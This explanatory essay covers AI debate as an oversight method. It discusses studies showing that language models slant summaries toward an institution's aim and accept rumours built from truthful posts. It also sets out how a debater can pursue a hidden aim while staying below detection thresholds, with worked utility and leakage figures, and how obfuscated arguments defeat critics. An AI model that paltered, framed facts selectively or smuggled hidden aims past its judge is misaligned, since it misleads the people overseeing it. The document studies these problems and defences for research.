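In selective framing, a debater steers the judge toward a conclusion by choosing, ordering or stressing statements that are each true. For example, B can't dispute the truth of A's three claims about the alert, the two operators on duty and their inaction.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can reverse which option most people prefer. When a disease threatened 600 people, most participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, most preferred the gamble. In 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient to promote a particular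 view of what the problem is, what caused it or who deserves blame. His definition covers framings that leave things out, as well as equivalent descriptions like Tversky and Kahneman's.

Paltering is deliberately giving someone a false impression with truthful statements. A palters if it knows where the alert went and chooses its three statements to hide this. A debater that never checked where the alert went could mislead the director just as badly.

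B can still add what A left out if B knows the missing fact and the rules allow it. B will find it harder to undo the effects of order, emphasis and tone, since there may be no missing fact to supply.

### How models slant a fixed set of facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured which of these techniques language models use. Its 160 scenarios covered eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario had someone facing a decision, an institution with an aim, and six facts the model was to treat as true. Three facts favoured the institution's aim and three weighed against it.

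Each model summarised the facts twice. The first time, its instructions were neutral. The second time, they gave it a role in the institution and an aim, such as increasing enrolment, without telling it how to pursue that aim. The researchers then compared the two summaries. These are some of their results, with higher numbers meaning a greater shift in the institution's favour:

| Model | Which facts it included | Which facts came first | How it described them |
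|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −0.004 | 0.035 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.196 |
| DeepSeek v4 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek v4, with reasoning | 0.002 | 0.171 | 0.305 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.085 | 0.234 |

The models hardly ever dropped an unfavourable fact. Even the highest inclusion score, Llama's 0.031, amounts to a difference of one fact in about every eleven scenarios. The order of the facts changed more, which the researchers measured by pairing each favourable fact with each unfavourable one and checking which came first. For DeepSeek with reasoning, the share of pairs with the favourable fact first rose by 17 percentage points.

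Wording changed most. A model judge rated each description as slanted towards the institution's aim (1), neutral (0) or slanted against it (−1), and the table shows how far the average moved. Calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900", for example, is slanted. Reasoning made DeepSeek's summaries more slanted overall, but it made one of the three Qwen models' summaries less slanted.

This pattern is discouraging for debate, because omissions are the easiest slant for an opponent to repair, and the models slanted their summaries mainly in other ways. However, the models had only six facts to summarise, so they had little reason to leave any out. A debater with hundreds of log entries and room for 40 words has to leave out nearly everything, so omission may matter much more in debates. JANUS measured only the summaries, so it doesn't show whether readers reached different decisions or whether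 an opposing summary would have cancelled the slant.

### When true reports lead to an unsupported conclusion

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether true statements mislead language models. They took 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, one AI system selected truthful material, a second arranged it into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts against the sources. The posts never presented the rumour as an established fact. A model then read the posts, reported what it thought had happened, and decided whether the posts supported the rumour.

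Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one example, posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* mentioned that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present when the attack began, and later that he had died. The model concluded that he was the first victim, with 92% confidence in its account of events. In another, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

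These models filled the gaps much as the director does when she hears that an alert went out and nobody acted. The arrangement of the material affected acceptance. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with a single system working from one prompt.

Voting and review offered little protection. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five runs of a model voted, and when another model reviewed their reports alongside the original posts. All five runs accepted the claim about Merabet, and so did the reviewer. The runs probably agreed because they made the same inference for the same reason.

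Nobody argued against the rumours, so the experiment shows what happens when an opponent misses the framing or stays silent. It also suggests what an objection should look like. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim without relying on the reader's own assumptions. Showing models its assessment improved their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. B could apply the same test by asking A which of its statements shows that the alert reached the night shift.

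The test suits claims about a single fact, such as a number or an identity, which made up about three quarters of the rumours. Causal claims are harder to test because no single log entry shows that, for example, a storage unit caused an outage. Even an honest debater could fail the test on such a claim.

A judge also cannot find the misleading statement by looking for the most influential one. Hu and colleagues found that removing the post that most influenced a model's belief weakened the rumour more than removing a random post. But in invented cases where the truth was known, valid evidence, which should influence belief, produced similar patterns.

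### Winning with a hidden aim

A debater may also frame the facts to influence something other than the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater that maximises

*U* = Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success at some hidden aim, and λ is the weight that the debater gives to that aim. The debater also keeps its chance of winning above some acceptable level. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance.

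Suppose B is honestly defending the operators but would also like the hospital to drop the company that supplied the storage unit. With λ = 0.1, B might compare two arguments:

| B's argument | Chance of winning | Chance that the hospital drops the supplier | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery record and error log | 80% | 10% | 0.81 |
| The same, with the supplier's past faults | 79% | 50% | 0.84 |

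B chooses the argument that mentions the supplier's past faults. A has no reason to defend the supplier, because A's score depends only on whether the operators caused the outage. The director gets the right verdict but a one-sided account of the supplier.

Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result about a formal version of debate. The debaters dispute a long computation with random steps, and at each step A reports the probability that the next digit will be 1. B may challenge any report that is too far off. A also knows a hidden fact, *Q*, which is either 1 or −1, and adds a tiny amount Δ × *Q* to each report. The result depends on a number *d*, which is larger when the outcome of the computation is more sensitive to small errors:

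- If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), A's chance of winning hardly changes.
- The information about *Q* in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until it reaches a substantial share of everything there is to know about *Q*.

The smallest *d* that the protocol allows in the result is 150, so Δ must stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, the transcript would reveal *Q* after roughly 2,400² (5.8 million) steps, even though no single report looks wrong.

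The proposed defence lets B challenge A's average error over the last *W* steps as well. This catches any steady shift of at least 1/(*d*√*W*), so catching a shift of 1/(16*d*) takes a window of 256 steps, and the judge has to do more work to check a longer window. An ordinary debate has no such numbers to average, but a developer could read many of B's debates together and check whether they always make suppliers look bad.

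The theorems concern how much information a transcript discloses, not whether it persuades a judge. The measure counts information even if no reader notices it, and the debater in the proof leaks a hidden fact accurately instead of creating a false belief. Holland and colleagues mention in a footnote that the hidden aim could be defined as moving the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target, but they don't analyse this. They show that a debater can win under the rules while pursuing other aims. The evidence that true statements can mislead comes from experiments like Hu and colleagues'.

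### How obfuscated arguments differ

The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* are a different problem. A dishonest debater breaks a question into so many difficult steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one, even when both debaters know there is one.

For example, A might present a 2,000-step reconstruction of the server's activity, concluding that a restart at ten past two would have saved the system. B knows this is wrong, because the storage unit was already dead, but can't say which step fails. With a smuggled premise, B's difficulty is different:

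| Problem | Can B say what is wrong? | Does B gain by saying so? |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers need a false premise | Yes, once B notices it | Usually not |
| The judge already believes a false premise | Yes, once B notices it | Only if the judge is likely to listen |
| A selects and arranges true statements | B can add missing facts but has no false statement to deny | Only if it affects the verdict |
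| A makes an obfuscated argument | No | It would if it could |

More computing power might help B find the faulty step in A's reconstruction, but it wouldn't give B a reason to contest a premise that both debaters need. Buhl and colleagues likewise list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements for debate to work.

### What prover-estimator debate can do about framing

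Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim.

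If neither debater can locate the flaw, Alice can't show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and Bob wins. Suppose her argument needs 20 independent claims to be true. If each has a 99% chance of being true, her conclusion has about an 82% chance. If Bob cautiously gives each claim 95%, that chance falls to about 36%, and Alice may be unable to prove that 95% is too low.

An honest Alice would also lose with such a delicate argument. She needs a stable one, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't much affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper. They accept that the protocol will reject some true claims for which no stable argument exists.

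Li and colleagues simplified the protocol and strengthened its guarantees. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her smaller claims to check. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when fewer than half do. She must have misreported more than a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob checks a random paper from her two thirds, he catches her at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too fragile.

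These protocols can help when a smuggled premise is part of one of the smaller claims. If A lists "the operators ignored the alert they received", B can give it a low probability without knowing where the alert went. A would then have to show that the probability is too low, and the debate would reach the question of whether the alert was delivered. This is an advantage over rules that require B to name what is wrong.

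They do much less about selective framing. B would have to give a high probability to each of A's three true statements about the alert, the staff rota and the lack of action. The error is in the step from these statements to the conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that the conclusion follows from the smaller claims. A protocol that enforced this would reject A's argument, but only if the person checking it noticed that the statements don't show that anyone saw the alert.

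A shared premise can also make a fragile argument look stable. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method for achieving stability assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. It is an informal post, and its author says that no debate specialist has checked it. A might offer five reports that the night shift had a warning, all based on the monitoring program's record of sending one. The reports look like five separate supports for the claim, but they all fail if an alert can be sent without arriving.

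Neither protocol can correct a premise that the judge believes. The debate ends with a person answering a small question, and the theory treats that answer as correct by definition. If the director would say that a sent alert is a received alert, a debater who agrees with her counts as honest. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on the same problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. They write that to go further, theorists will have to assume something about how people judge.
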